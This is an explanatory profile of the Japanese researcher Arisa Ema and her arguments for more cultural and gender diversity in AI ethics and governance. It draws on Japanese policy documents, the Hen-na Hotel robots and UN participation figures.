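# Arisa Ema on Cultural Diversity and Non-Western Perspectives in AI Ethics

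## Who Arisa Ema is and how she came to AI ethics

Arisa Ema is a Japanese researcher at the University of Tokyo who studies how artificial intelligence and society shape each other. She works on AI ethics and AI governance, overlapping fields concerned with how people should build and use AI and who should hold them to it. Since the mid-2010s, governments, companies and professional bodies have published many statements of AI principles, most of them centred on similar terms, such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Ema has helped write several of the Japanese ones. She has also argued that the discussion behind such documents needs more cultural diversity, both in who takes part and in whose experience of living with machines counts as evidence. She criticises Japan as readily as the West, does not attack "Western" ethics in general, and rejects the relativist view that nobody can call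 another culture's technology good or bad.

Ema's online curriculum vitae, *Arisa EMA / 江間 有沙*, dates her present post as associate professor at the university's Tokyo College to November 2023. It also lists a visiting post since 2017 at the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, a Japanese research centre, and a seat on the board of the Japan Deep Learning Association. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会 構成員* (2026), dated 7 August 2026, lists her as a member of the ministry's study group on AI governance, still with her Tokyo College post. The Cabinet Office's *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿* lists her as one of eight expert members of the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council at its launch in May 2023. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿*, an undated but later list, also includes her on the government's AI Strategy Expert Panel. Abroad, she joined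 the Future of Work group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, and the Ema Laboratory was still posting students' articles from that project in March 2026. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments have adopted, lists her in *Arisa Ema* as a member of its Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability. She has also served on the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI.

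### Cases before theories

Ema works in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. STS researchers use methods from sociology, anthropology and history. A philosopher may ask whether a care robot can really care for anyone, while an STS researcher is more likely to visit the care home and find out what the designers assumed about the residents and whose working day changed when the robot arrived.

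In *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots, with Arisa Ema*, a talk for the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, Ema (2018) said she was not an ethicist, a psychologist or a philosopher. She placed herself nearer to sociology and anthropology, with an interest in concrete case studies. The remark is partly modesty, but it also reflects how she argues. She starts from a case, such as a hotel that uses robots for some of its cleaning, and asks what the people involved wanted and what they got, rather than applying a theory of right action to machines. A case can show that people in one place arranged things differently, and it can cast doubt on a claim that there is only one way to do it, but it cannot by itself show that their arrangement was a good one. To address that, Ema usually asks "what kind of society we want to live in" and puts the question to as many kinds of people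 as she can gather.

Her reason for gathering them also comes from STS. In her profile at Tokyo College, she writes that information technology reproduces the power relations of the society that makes it, including biases its designers do not know they have. If that is right, designers cannot find all of those biases by examining their own work more closely, and they need people with other perspectives. Ema values diverse participants because they help find errors and because including them is fair to those left out. Much of her later argument about culture rests on this idea.

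In the University of Tokyo's *A “general health practitioner” of AI and society* (2020), a profile with an interview, she said the role of STS was to point out underlying problems in a society and push it to deal with them. She compared herself to a general practitioner who refers people to the right specialist in law, policy or business. She also said that she wanted to keep moving between "observer and performer". She has done so throughout her career, and her work is harder to interpret because she often writes about committees she sits on.

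### The 2014 journal cover

Ema traces her entry into AI ethics to a dispute over a picture, which gave her a specific case to study and a cause to work for. She had already written her 2012 doctoral dissertation on public attitudes to surveillance technology. The National Institute of Informatics' grant record, *Ema Arisa 江間 有沙*, also lists a talk she gave to Japanese roboticists in September 2013 on what society expects of robots meant to put people at ease.

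In 2014 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's main association of AI researchers, shortened the title of its journal to *Artificial Intelligence* and gave it a new cover. The journal's editorial board had held a competition among members for the design. According to Wright's *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), the winning entry showed a humanoid maid who looked like a young woman, with a broom in one hand and a book in the other. The journal explained that the drawing depicted a vacuum cleaner in human form.

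The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, whom Wright quotes, objected that the image equated women with housework and implied that reading distracts them from it. Critics on social media turned from the drawing to the society itself. Men overwhelmingly dominated the society and its leadership, and the members who judged the entries had apparently seen no problem. The BBC carried the story abroad. To an STS researcher this was close to a textbook case, because the drawing expressed an assumption about who cleans and who does research that the researchers had not noticed they held.

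Wright credits Ema, a JSAI member, with successfully lobbying the society for an ethics committee. Ema says less about her role in her own accounts. In the 2018 talk, she says only that the society took heavy criticism as a chance to start thinking about its social responsibilities, and that she considered this a good opportunity. The committee brought in outsiders, including a journalist, the director of a consulting company and a science fiction novelist. Ema joined the committee and was its vice chair by September 2019. She and three colleagues also wrote a research paper on the dispute and presented it in 2015 at a large conference on human-computer interaction.

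In a 2020 interview with APF Canada, a foundation concerned with Canada's relations with Asia, Ema said the same incident led her and her colleagues to found Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility (AIR) in 2014. AIR brought together AI and robotics researchers, a philosopher, an anthropologist and specialists in sociology and law. Its work included a technology assessment of about 130 pages for the National Diet Library, which serves Japan's parliament. Ema said the assessment deliberately set out research trends in each field and other countries' responses to them, rather than a vision. In 2016 she and eleven co-authors published a survey that asked various stakeholders how far they would entrust driving, nursing and disaster prevention to AI.

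JSAI released the ethics committee's Ethical Guidelines in 2017. They commit members to contribute to humanity, obey the law, respect privacy, act fairly and with integrity, and communicate with society, and a final article extends the code to AI itself. They were a less satisfying answer to the row that had prompted the committee's work, because they never mention sexism or gender discrimination. The committee's chair wrote in a blog post that the guidelines were "expressing what is obvious", and quoted a colleague who hoped they would show the public that AI researchers were not mad scientists. The chair also assured members that there was no pressing plan to check papers or projects against the code.

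Wright concludes that the society had recast a justified complaint about its members' attitudes as a failure to explain itself to the public. The blog post gives good support for that reading. In the committee's defence, codes of this kind set out general duties, this one includes fairness, and Ema herself compares it to the codes of the big American engineering and computing associations. Still, the code grew out of a dispute over sexism and could have used the word. The omission does not reflect a lack of interest on Ema's part, as she has continued to criticise Japanese AI policy over gender, including the small share of women on a government council that she had joined herself.

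### Researchers' ethics, AI ethics and ethical AI

By then "ethics" covered several different discussions, and people at the same meeting could talk past one another. In the 2018 talk, Ema proposed a rough way to divide them, joking that only a non-ethicist would be brave enough to try.

*Researchers' ethics* concerns the social responsibility of researchers in any field, including chemistry as well as AI. Ema's example is the stance a researcher takes towards autonomous weapons. *AI ethics* deals with the technology's effects on people and with the rules, standards and laws meant to control it. It includes the effect of automation on jobs and most of Ema's own work. *Ethical AI* is more philosophical. People who try to build a moral machine have to define concepts such as rights or autonomy, and may end up revising them, along with their view of how humans and machines relate.

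She adapted the scheme from neuroethics, where scholars distinguish the ethics of neuroscience (may we scan this person's brain?) from the neuroscience of ethics (what happens in a brain that makes a moral choice?). AI ethics corresponds to the ethics of neuroscience, and ethical AI to the neuroscience of ethics. Researchers' ethics has no counterpart in neuroethics' pair, and she probably wanted a separate category for it because of her experience with JSAI. She puts the JSAI code in that category, as a code of conduct for researchers, although its article on AI's own obedience would seem to fit better under ethical AI.

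The categories classify questions, so a single technology can fall under all three. An autonomous weapon, for example, raises the questions of whether engineers should refuse to build it, whether diplomats should ban it, and whether a machine can be responsible for a death. The categories also help clarify claims about culture. Someone who says that "Japanese AI ethics is different" could mean that Japanese researchers feel different duties, that Japan regulates differently, or that Japanese people think of machines differently, and evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

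### ELSI, Society 5.0 and the principle documents

ELSI, an abbreviation that recurs in Japanese policy on AI, stands for the ethical, legal and social implications of a technology. The molecular biologist James Watson introduced the phrase on 1 October 1988, at the press conference on his appointment to lead the Human Genome Project, according to *第12回 ELSIとデジタル立憲主義* (2026), an article in webあかし, a Japanese publisher's web magazine. Watson proposed to spend 3 per cent of the project's research money on studying such implications, so the three-billion-dollar programme would include work that might slow it down from the start. Japan's national science plan for 2006–2010 gave the subject its own section. European funders have since moved towards "responsible research and innovation", while several Japanese universities have opened ELSI centres since 2020. The term has also broadened and can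 now mean any non-technical problem with a new technology.

Ema has worked within this framework and also criticised it. In 2021 she published *ELSI is Our Next Battlefield* with Koichi Mikami, Jusaku Minari and Go Yoshizawa. As Wright summarises the paper, Japanese policy treats ELSI as problems to clear away so that society can benefit from a technology; ethicists arrive after engineers have made their choices, and social scientists risk helping a programme they ought to question. Wright applies this argument to the country's AI principles as a whole and accuses the state of ethics-washing, that is, using principles to look responsible while changing little.

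Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's vision of a society that merges digital and physical systems. It first appeared in the science plan that the government adopted in 2016, in which AI is one of the foundations of this society. It is called 5.0 because it would follow hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information societies. The idea especially influenced the last of the documents below.

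| Document | Date | Issuing body | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSAI Ethical Guidelines | 2017 | JSAI | Code of conduct for the society's members |
| Draft AI R&D Guidelines | 2017 | Conference toward AI Network Society, under the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | Nine principles for developers, as a proposal for international discussion |
| AI Utilization Guidelines | Draft 2018, revised 2019 | The same conference | Ten principles, mainly for users and service providers |
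| Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | March 2019 | A council of the Cabinet Office | Three basic values and seven principles |

None of them has legal force. The R&D draft describes itself as soft law, meaning non-binding guidance, and warns in capital letters that it should not be taken as a step towards regulation. Ema sat on the committees behind the JSAI code, the R&D draft and the Social Principles, so all three are partly her work, but they are committee texts, not statements of her views.

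The Social Principles matter most for her argument. Their three basic values are dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Seven principles come under these values: human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. The document also calls for an "AI-ready society", one that has made the changes it needs to benefit fully from AI. Wright objects that this makes society adapt to the technology. Ema instead asks people to decide what society they want and then design the technology for it. A year after publication, she told APF Canada that Japanese interest in AI still centred on economic innovation and that inclusion and sustainability still received little attention, even though her council had made them basic values.

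It is unclear how distinctively Japanese these documents are. Wright interviewed three unnamed members of the government committees in 2021. One said that the ministry's conference had assembled its principles from existing sets, including those of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the Future of Life Institute, both based in the United States. A member of the Cabinet Office council described a similar process there, and the minutes confirm that members closely compared their wording with the European Commission's guidelines. The council did debate one "uniquely Japanese" principle, a ban on military AI in the spirit of the constitution's renunciation of war. Most members hesitated over something so political, and they dropped it to keep international agreement possible. The council member Wright interviewed concluded that the published text contained no specifically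 Japanese values.

The interviewees disagreed about the phrase "AI network society". One saw a Japanese way of thinking in it, because it treats humans and machines as interdependent and does not set subject against object. Another attributed it to a dispute among three ministries over which should be responsible for AI, in which the communications ministry had a claim to networks. Three anonymous interviews are not enough to determine who was right. The dropped principle is clearer evidence that a country can help draft a text without getting its particular values into it, because a Japanese council left out a distinctive national commitment so that other countries would accept the text.

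## Her case that the global discussion is too Western

Ema makes her case about participation mainly in two texts. In March 2021 JSAI's journal carried a special issue that she edited, in which women who work on AI ethics abroad explained their projects to Japanese readers. Its English version is *From AI Principles to Practice*, by Ema, Gal and colleagues. She came back to the subject in a working paper on the problems and prospects of AI governance, *AI ガバナンスの課題と展望* (2023). Neither text sets the argument out in order, so this version joins up remarks that she makes some pages, or two years, apart:

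1. The same people, most of them from Western countries, keep turning up at international meetings on AI.
2. The principles that organisations publish use much the same words everywhere.
3. People who agree on the words can still disagree about what the words require.
4. Somebody has to settle that disagreement when principles turn into tests and rules, and people who are absent have no say in how.

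Ema bases her claim about meetings on her own experience as a participant, not on a count of attendees, and she words it cautiously. In her introduction to the special issue, she writes that she had attended several international multistakeholder meetings, which bring together governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and that in "a few cases" she met the same group of people. She adds that most participants in international discussions come from Western countries and that few Japanese take part.

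Ema supports her point about shared words by comparing two reviews of published principles, one by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. She judges their lists almost the same. Fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, security and accountability appear on both, but the Harvard list also includes human rights and human control of technology, while the Chinese list includes collaboration, sharing and artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities). These unshared items are the place to look for cultural differences in principles, if there are any, and Ema passes over them quickly.

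Her example of hidden disagreement is fairness, which can refer to the outcome of a process or to the process itself. She gives it one sentence, so the following case is invented to illustrate it. Suppose a bank's AI system lends to anyone with five years of salaried work. A hundred people apply from a city and 60 qualify, while a hundred apply from a farming district and 20 qualify. The system applies the same rule to everyone, but the farming district gets a third as many loans. An engineer who wants fair outcomes will change the rule, perhaps by counting income from harvests, which an engineer who wants a fair process may call special treatment. Both could sincerely agree to a principle of fairness and still disagree about the rule.

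The last step of Ema's argument, that the people taking part in a discussion decide what "fairness" will mean, takes the most reconstruction. She doesn't say this outright, but her remarks point to it. She writes that countries which decline to accept a value drop out of the discussion of that value, and that the shared values already carry biases when people put them into practice. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence gives some support in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards bodies by mid-2024 and found no agreed definition among those bodies of fairness, safety or transparency. So committees are settling the meanings piecemeal, in technical documents that few outsiders read. Ema sat on the advisory body, but its report is a majority text that no member had to endorse in full, so it can't be taken as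 her own opinion.

The special issue has the fault she complains of, and she admits it. Its authors were mainly from Europe and the United States, and she already knew them all. None writes from an institution in Africa, the Middle East or Southeast Asia, which are among the regions where she thinks excellent people are leading the discussion. She blames lack of time, since the authors had about a month to write, over the New Year holidays. The explanation is believable, and it also suggests how a narrow circle can stay narrow without anyone intending it, because an editor in a hurry writes to people she knows.

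### Who writes the documents and who signs them

In the working paper, Ema relies on *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, a 2019 survey of 84 documents by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. *Escaping the Western Cosm-Ethical Hegemony* (Goffi, 2021) reports that 57 of the 84 came from Western countries, more than half of those from the United States and the United Kingdom, and that Africa appeared only through international organisations. Jobin and her co-authors identified eleven principles in the documents. None occurred in every document, though five occurred in more than half. They also found "significant semantic and conceptual divergences" in how the documents interpreted the principles, which is good evidence for Ema's point about words.

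The survey is now dated, and it counted texts. It did not measure how much people argued about AI or whose arguments had influence. Ema's summary blurs this distinction a little. She reports that ethical discussion in Africa and Central Asia has not advanced as far as in the West, but a region can publish few guidelines and still have plenty of discussion.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence found that 118 of 193 countries had joined none of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN system. The seven were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a GPAI declaration, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

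| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because these countries are the members of the G7 and one of the initiatives was the G7's own statement. The 118 figure is stronger evidence, although the body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which come from forums with far wider membership. Signing also doesn't prove influence, since a government can endorse a text that others wrote.

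These figures fit "too Western" only roughly. Japan and nearly all Eastern European states are included, and the countries left out are mostly poorer ones. Ema's complaint that few Japanese people take part can still be true, because a government can join every initiative while hardly any of its citizens follow the discussion. She makes a similar point in her commentary, where she says that the government leads Japan's debate on values, small groups of experts decide, and the results then go out to the international community, while Japanese companies show little sensitivity to fairness, accountability and transparency.

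The UN has since acted on the problem of representation. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI, which Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls a direct product of the advisory body's recommendation. The United Nations says more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. It weighed geographical and gender balance as well as expertise in choosing 40 of them. IISD's *UN Secretary General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists nominees from Nigeria, Pakistan, Senegal, Uganda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, as well as Japan. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States had asked for a recorded vote and that opponents argued the panel overstepped the UN's mandate. The panel will publish yearly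 assessments of the evidence but won't write rules, so it broadens participation in assessing AI more than in governing it.

On gender, Ema's comparison favours Europe. She told APF Canada that women made up 13.8 per cent of the council that wrote Japan's Social Principles and 43.1 per cent of the European group that wrote the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. She treats the gap as a Japanese social problem that has little to do with AI, and points out that Japan ranked last in the G7 in the 2020 Global Gender Gap Report. She repeats the Japanese figure in the special issue, for which she chose only women as authors, a composition she herself calls biased.

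### The African speakers

On 3 March 2023 the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, where Ema then worked, held a webinar with the electronics company NEC on what Japan could learn from African approaches to AI ethics. The institute's *Learnings from the African Approach towards AI Ethics* (2023) summarises the talks. Ema was not one of the speakers, but she cites the event in her working paper as a case of people from the Global South questioning principles that rest only on Western norms.

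Deshni Govender, a lawyer in South Africa who works for GIZ, the German government's development agency, criticized international rankings of AI readiness after going through one on which African countries rank low. She said that Western countries set the "global standards" behind such rankings, and everyone then takes Western thinking to be international. A group that is trying to catch up, she said, gets no say in how others measure it. She contrasted a Western emphasis on individual rights and independence with an African outlook based on religion and ritual.

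In her footnote on the webinar, Ema reports that the speakers said a community in African cultures, for instance through its chief, may make decisions about marriage, business or medical treatment that Western norms leave to the individual. The institute's summary includes Govender's general contrast but not these examples, so the evidence for them is Ema's report.

If the speakers are right, a hospital that asks patients to consent to an AI diagnosis by ticking a box on a screen is asking some patients who don't expect to decide alone, because elders in their communities decide about treatment. That doesn't mean the screen's designers should ask the elders instead. A young woman whose chief decides on her marriage may not agree with the chief, and inviting the chief to an international meeting would make it more geographically diverse but still leave her out. Ema rejects relativism, so she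 can't simply defer to local custom here, and she raises the problem in a footnote without resolving it.

The speakers also represent only a small part of Africa. All three worked in South Africa or Kenya, which the organisers describe as well-resourced, and two worked for the German agency GIZ. In the institute's summary of the discussion about what sets African AI ethics apart, nobody mentions community decisions. Nathan Ross-Adams, a South African technology lawyer, said that Africans take policies from around the world and tailor them. Mark Irura Gachara, who worked for GIZ in Kenya, named diversity, accountability and transparency, which a European committee might also have listed.

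Their more concrete examples are easier to accept. Ross-Adams said that lenders in Africa assess borrowers with AI built on American and European data, which disadvantages some racial groups. Govender warned that a company can erase a language's regional varieties by treating the language as uniform, and asked whether speakers of indigenous languages get a fair return for the data they supply. People can recognize these problems without a theory of African values, but someone has to know the local facts. That need is Ema's original reason for wanting more kinds of people involved.

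### Does a wider meeting decide differently?

Including more people in the discussion may change nothing. Ema takes this objection from one of her own authors, Tina Park of the Partnership on AI, a San Francisco non-profit whose members include many technology companies. Park calls the problem the "inclusion illusion" ("inclusive illusion" in Ema's commentary, which she put into English in a week with the help of machine translation). An organisation collects opinions from outsiders, ignores them, and then cites the consultation as proof of its legitimacy. Counting participants makes this easier, because the number can rise while the decisions stay the same.

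Park gives an example from her own organisation, which worked with a University of Washington laboratory in 2019 to hold three panels in Seattle. People whom developers rarely consult commented on a draft about documenting machine-learning systems. The method required the organisers to pay the panellists and treat their experience as expertise. Even so, Park writes, nothing could guarantee that the final product would reflect the panellists' comments, because the project's leaders still controlled the writing.

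She also cites Twitter, which had tested its image-cropping system for bias and was trying to diversify its staff, yet missed the system's preference for white faces until a user noticed it two years after launch. The example both supports and complicates her argument. An outsider found an error that insiders had missed, as she would expect, but did so by using the product, and a seat on an ethics committee would not obviously have helped.

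Nationality is a poor guide to whose experience someone brings. Park mentions a lawsuit against American technology companies by Dalit engineers, who are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy. They allege that higher-caste Indian interviewers and managers keep them from getting hired, yet a company could count those managers towards its diversity. Ema accepts the general point and asks for a system in which marginalised people take part in decisions, but she doesn't describe one. Japan's council also dropped a ban on military AI from a text it fully controlled, which should make her cautious too.

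A second objection is that diverse meetings don't work. Ema recalls a Japanese bureaucrat who complained to her about chaotic meetings without direction or agenda, and doubted that such a mixed group could produce anything. She calls this a typically Japanese reaction, because in Japan people often negotiate the agenda and even the outcome beforehand. She replies that the powerful should not be the only ones to decide. But she concedes that the discussions are often incoherent and keep returning to the same problems, and that people with common values might decide faster and better. She wants people with the training to hold such a dialogue together, along with a belief that pursuing diversity benefits humanity.

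Ema gives no example of a mixed meeting that reached a better decision than a uniform one, so her view remains a belief. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence reports from its own year of work that "diversity need not lead to discord". Its members came from different regions and professions and still agreed on a long report, which disproves the strongest form of the bureaucrat's complaint. But they were describing their own success. They also had a secretariat, terms of reference and a deadline, and the bureaucrat might say he was asking only for these.

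### Do priorities differ by country?

If people everywhere wanted the same things from AI, it would matter less who attends. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined a medical, financial or educational situation and chose eleven times between two AI systems. Each system had four ethical features, drawn at random from the eleven principles of the 2019 survey. This let the researchers estimate how much each principle influenced people's choices.

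Privacy, fairness and transparency ranked highest overall, and sustainability and solidarity ranked lowest. A system labelled with privacy instead of solidarity had about 25 per cent better odds of being chosen. The countries differed most over avoiding harm, which had a weight of 0.14 overall, 0.36 in Australia and 0.04 in China. Privacy showed a similar gap, with 0.37 in Australia and 0.08 in China, where fairness and transparency counted for more. Germans didn't differ significantly from the average on anything, and Americans differed significantly only on trust.

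Three things weaken this apparent support for Ema. Chinese participants gave lower weights to nine of the eleven principles, which could mean that they cared less or that they chose less consistently, and the researchers' test for differences between countries can't distinguish the two. The researchers also recruited the Chinese participants through a different platform, and this group was on average almost ten years younger than the American one. Finally, the situation mattered about as much as the country did. A medical setting raised the weight of avoiding harm by 0.15, and Chinese participants' weight for privacy was below the average by the same amount.

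The best-fitting model grouped people by their pattern of choices instead of by country and setting. The largest group, 47 per cent of the sample, was more common in China and had no clear preference except that someone should be responsible. Carroll and colleagues call these people "ethically disengaged" and suggest they may be trusting institutions to handle the details. For them, oversight may matter more than a longer consultation.

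The study included only one non-Western country, China, and no Japanese participants, so it supports few conclusions about "the West" and "the rest". It also doesn't test Ema's central claim. Participants all saw the same short description of fairness, a system "designed to be fair in operation", and weighed it against other features. They didn't have to say whether fair meant equal treatment or equal results. To test her example, researchers would have to give people in several countries cases like that of the bank and the farmers, and ask which rule was fair.

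### Goffi and Coeckelbergh

Other writers have taken the complaint further than Ema. Goffi, of the Global AI Ethics Institute in Paris, accuses the West of "cosm-ethics", his word for ethical language used as make-up on commercial and strategic interests. He mainly criticizes the European Union, which he thinks competes by exporting norms because it can't match the United States and China on technology. He argues that strictly universal values don't exist, because if they did, nobody would have to struggle for a global agreement. He would let each region set its own limits on AI, with a neutral body to mediate between them.

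Struggle is weak evidence that people share no values. Two parents can both value their child's health and still fight over every meal. Goffi also calls respect for cultural diversity an "essential imperative" and cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to support it, which is odd if no value binds everyone. Ema avoids both problems because she grants that the values are largely shared and looks for the disagreement in how they are used. She agrees with Goffi that ethics can be a cover. She repeats the charge by Mia Shah-Dand, another of her authors, that companies use AI ethics as a smokescreen, and says that everyone in the field, including herself, should keep it in mind. But she is criticising powerful companies and the researchers they fund, while Goffi is criticising a civilisation.

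Coeckelbergh (2025), a philosopher in Vienna, asks whether a global ethics of AI is possible at all, and his view of culture is close to Ema's. He defends pluralism, the view that people can share some core values but interpret them differently, and must find common ground through dialogue instead of fixing it in advance. As in her fairness case, people interpret the same value differently in one of his examples, invoking human dignity both to defend care robots for the elderly and to oppose them. He also thinks that absent voices could change more than the interpretation of existing principles. Māori thought, for instance, treats rivers and forests as part of one living whole, and New Zealand's Whanganui River has legal personhood on that basis. Someone who holds this view may ask how AI affects the river, which no definition of fairness between people would address.

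He is more pessimistic than Ema about politics. He regards rivalry between states as the main obstacle, ahead of cultural difference, because dialogue requires a willingness to be vulnerable, which nationalism rules out. The American vote against the scientific panel, months after he wrote, fits that explanation better than one based on clashing values. As a fallback, he suggests a minimal contract in which states accept a few rules on AI because the alternative is worse for all of them. That might work without moral agreement, but it would need only the states strong enough to threaten one another, and most of the 118 countries outside the seven initiatives are not that strong.

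## What her Japanese cases show about robots and AI

Ema mostly contributes cases from Japan to the discussion of AI, including two hotels, a hologram companion, an unusual article in a code of ethics and a singer who had been dead for 30 years. She puts less emphasis on a special Japanese bond with machines than foreign readers may expect. Her research group, Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility (AIR), published its report for the parliamentary library in English as *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence/Robotics and Work/Employment* (2018). In the preface, Ema and Hiromitsu Hattori mention the common view that the Japanese are more optimistic than others about robots at work. They reply that experts all over the world are reorganising their tasks around AI, and that outsiders hear little about Japan because of the language barrier.

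### Two hotels

Ema (2018), in *Tasks and Values*, contrasts a hotel that treats robots as the main staff and people as their support with an inn that uses robots to support people. The hotel is the Hen-na Hotel, whose name means "strange hotel" and also suggests change. It opened in 2015 at a theme park in Nagasaki Prefecture. A robot dinosaur greets guests at the front desk, other machines carry bags and answer questions, and guests hardly see an employee. The inn is Kagaya, a long-established luxury inn in Ishikawa Prefecture that keeps its machinery out of sight. Staff at such inns serve dinner in the guests' rooms, and carrying the dishes there was a heavy part of the job. Kagaya spent 70 million yen on an automatic system that moves the meals through the building, so attendants have more time for guests.

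The Hen-na Hotel's managers first hoped that cleaning robots would let them employ fewer cleaners. The robots could manage the corridors, which need constant cleaning. People still had to clean the bedrooms, because a guest who finds a hair or dust in a corner will complain. Ema concludes that machines take over tasks before they take over whole jobs, and that some of a cleaner's work turns into looking after the robot.

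Many economists had made the point about tasks before her, but she adds that the choice of tasks to automate depends on what a business wants to offer. A hotel that sells efficiency and privacy can put a machine at the desk, but an inn that sells personal attention would lose its reason to exist if it did the same. So she tells managers that "mimicry is not an option" when they want robots because their competitors have them.

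Her two accounts of the staff savings don't match. In the essay, robots have cut the Hen-na Hotel's staff to about one third of what it would otherwise be. In her Carnegie Council talk two months later, Ema said the hotel had reduced its employees "by a third". If the hotel would otherwise need 30 people, the first figure would mean a staff of about 10 and the second a staff of 20.

The essay is probably right. The hotel was new and had no earlier staff to cut, so the figure only makes sense as a comparison with an ordinary hotel. The essay makes that comparison, but the talk leaves it out. The hospitality chapter that Ema wrote with Hirotaka Osawa for the parliamentary report gives no figure. Sayori Kodama's *ロボットホテルの可能性と課題* (2020), a Japanese study of robot hotels, reports that seven people ran 100 rooms at one later branch and ten ran 200 rooms at another. Those numbers make the larger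 saving believable, although they come from different buildings and Kodama doesn't compare them with an ordinary hotel's staffing.

Within four years of opening, the hotel had got rid of about half of its roughly 243 robots. The bedroom assistant mistook snoring for speech and woke guests by talking to them. Porter robots couldn't get past one another in the corridors. Digital Trends' *A Japanese hotel fires half its robot staff*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the cuts to the extra work the robots made for people. The Economist, quoted in Hospitality Net's *Robot-run hotels are here, but guests have mixed reviews*, reported that the hotel had to take on more staff to help and repair the robots. This seems to conflict with Ema's account of a large saving, but both can be true if the hotel needed fewer people than an ordinary one but more than its managers had planned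 for.

The failures support her argument about values better than her staffing figure does. According to the Japanese abstract of AIR's *「変なホテル」訪問*, when the group visited in 2016, the hotel defined its value partly as service that doesn't interfere with the guest. The manager told them it would suit people who really wanted privacy. A robot that starts conversations at night is a poor fit for that aim, even if it works well.

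Kodama cites a magazine survey of about 1,000 consumers living in Japan that points to the same conclusion. In the survey, 473 people liked having staff carry luggage to a guest's room, and 78 did not. Only 51 liked having a shop assistant ask where they had come from, and 483 did not. These results suggest that customers welcomed help with luggage but mostly did not want small talk. The hotel had automated both.

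The chain has since settled on a mix of people and machines. WIRED's *Want a Different Kind of Work Trip?* (2025) counts about 150 robots at the check-in desks or in the rooms of 14 Japanese branches. A newer room robot switches the lights and air conditioning on and off and answers simple questions. The Hustle's *Get ready for robot hotels* attributes the chain's rebound during the pandemic to low prices and contactless service. It adds that the robots now work as a novelty, and that the one in the bedrooms can perform more than 70 dances. The robots have kept their guest-facing roles partly as entertainment, a different value from the efficiency Ema described.

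She says less about the workers. Osawa and Ema discuss emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for work in which employees must manage their own feelings to suit the customer. They expect robots to relieve staff of some of it, but say staff may then receive less gratitude and fewer smiles. Ema also writes that suffering at work will keep rising until each worker can refuse technologies that feel invasive or controlling. But her evidence in the talk comes from an interview with the manager, and she doesn't report whether the cleaners wanted the robots or could have refused them.

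Ema doesn't say so, but the comparison shows that a national fondness for robots can't explain why one hotel put them at the front desk and the other hid them, since both hotels are Japanese. The price of a room and the kind of guest who pays it can explain the difference. The two hotels therefore don't represent a single "Japanese approach" to service robots.

### Gatebox and judgement across cultures

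In the same talk, Ema showed videos of two products for the home. Gatebox displays an animated young woman inside a container, and the video presents her as a young man's partner. The second product, a robot that moves around the house, is more like a child or a pet. Ema compared the two because they have similar functions. Both recognise faces and connect to other devices in the home. But their makers offer the owner different kinds of relationship, which a list of technical functions would not show.

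The man in the Gatebox video seems happy, but viewers disagreed about whether to be happy for him. Ema quoted a YouTube commenter who said they now understood why Japan's population was shrinking. Some of her colleagues called the girl in the box "immoral", while others liked the idea. Ema saw a possible gender problem, as well as questions about privacy and nudging (steering people's choices through design).

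She rejected relativism in judging another country's technology, but she wanted people to respect each other's country or culture "to some extent" and then explain why they find a technology unacceptable.

The YouTube joke would fail this test because whoever made it judged a whole country by one advertisement. An objection that Gatebox sells the image of a woman kept at home by a man would pass, because people in Japan could consider and answer it. Some of them would agree, since Japanese critics raised a similar objection in 2014 to the maid on the cover of JSAI's journal. Respect in this sense mostly means finding out how people in the other country already disagree among themselves, rather than assuming that a product sold in Tokyo reflects the views of everyone there.

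Ema doesn't say what should happen if both sides give their reasons and still disagree. For a device in one man's flat, perhaps nothing needs to happen. This omission matters more when a company exports the product, or when several countries must agree on a rule allowing or banning it. She offered the videos to start a cross-cultural discussion, and her advice is good for that purpose.

### AI as a "quasi-member of society"

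The ninth and last article of JSAI's ethical guidelines requires AI to follow the other articles, as JSAI's members must, to become "a member or a quasi-member of society", meaning human society. The article grants nothing to an AI that meets this condition, and it doesn't define a quasi-member. Nobody can reprimand a program as an association can reprimand a researcher, so in practice the duty falls on the people who build it, whom the first eight articles already cover.

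Ema told her American audience that this article made the code unique, and that it came from the researchers' wish to create an artificial intelligence like a human being. Although she had helped write the code, she then questioned the article, saying that many people don't have enough rights and that Japanese people who talk of building humanlike robots should think more deeply about that.

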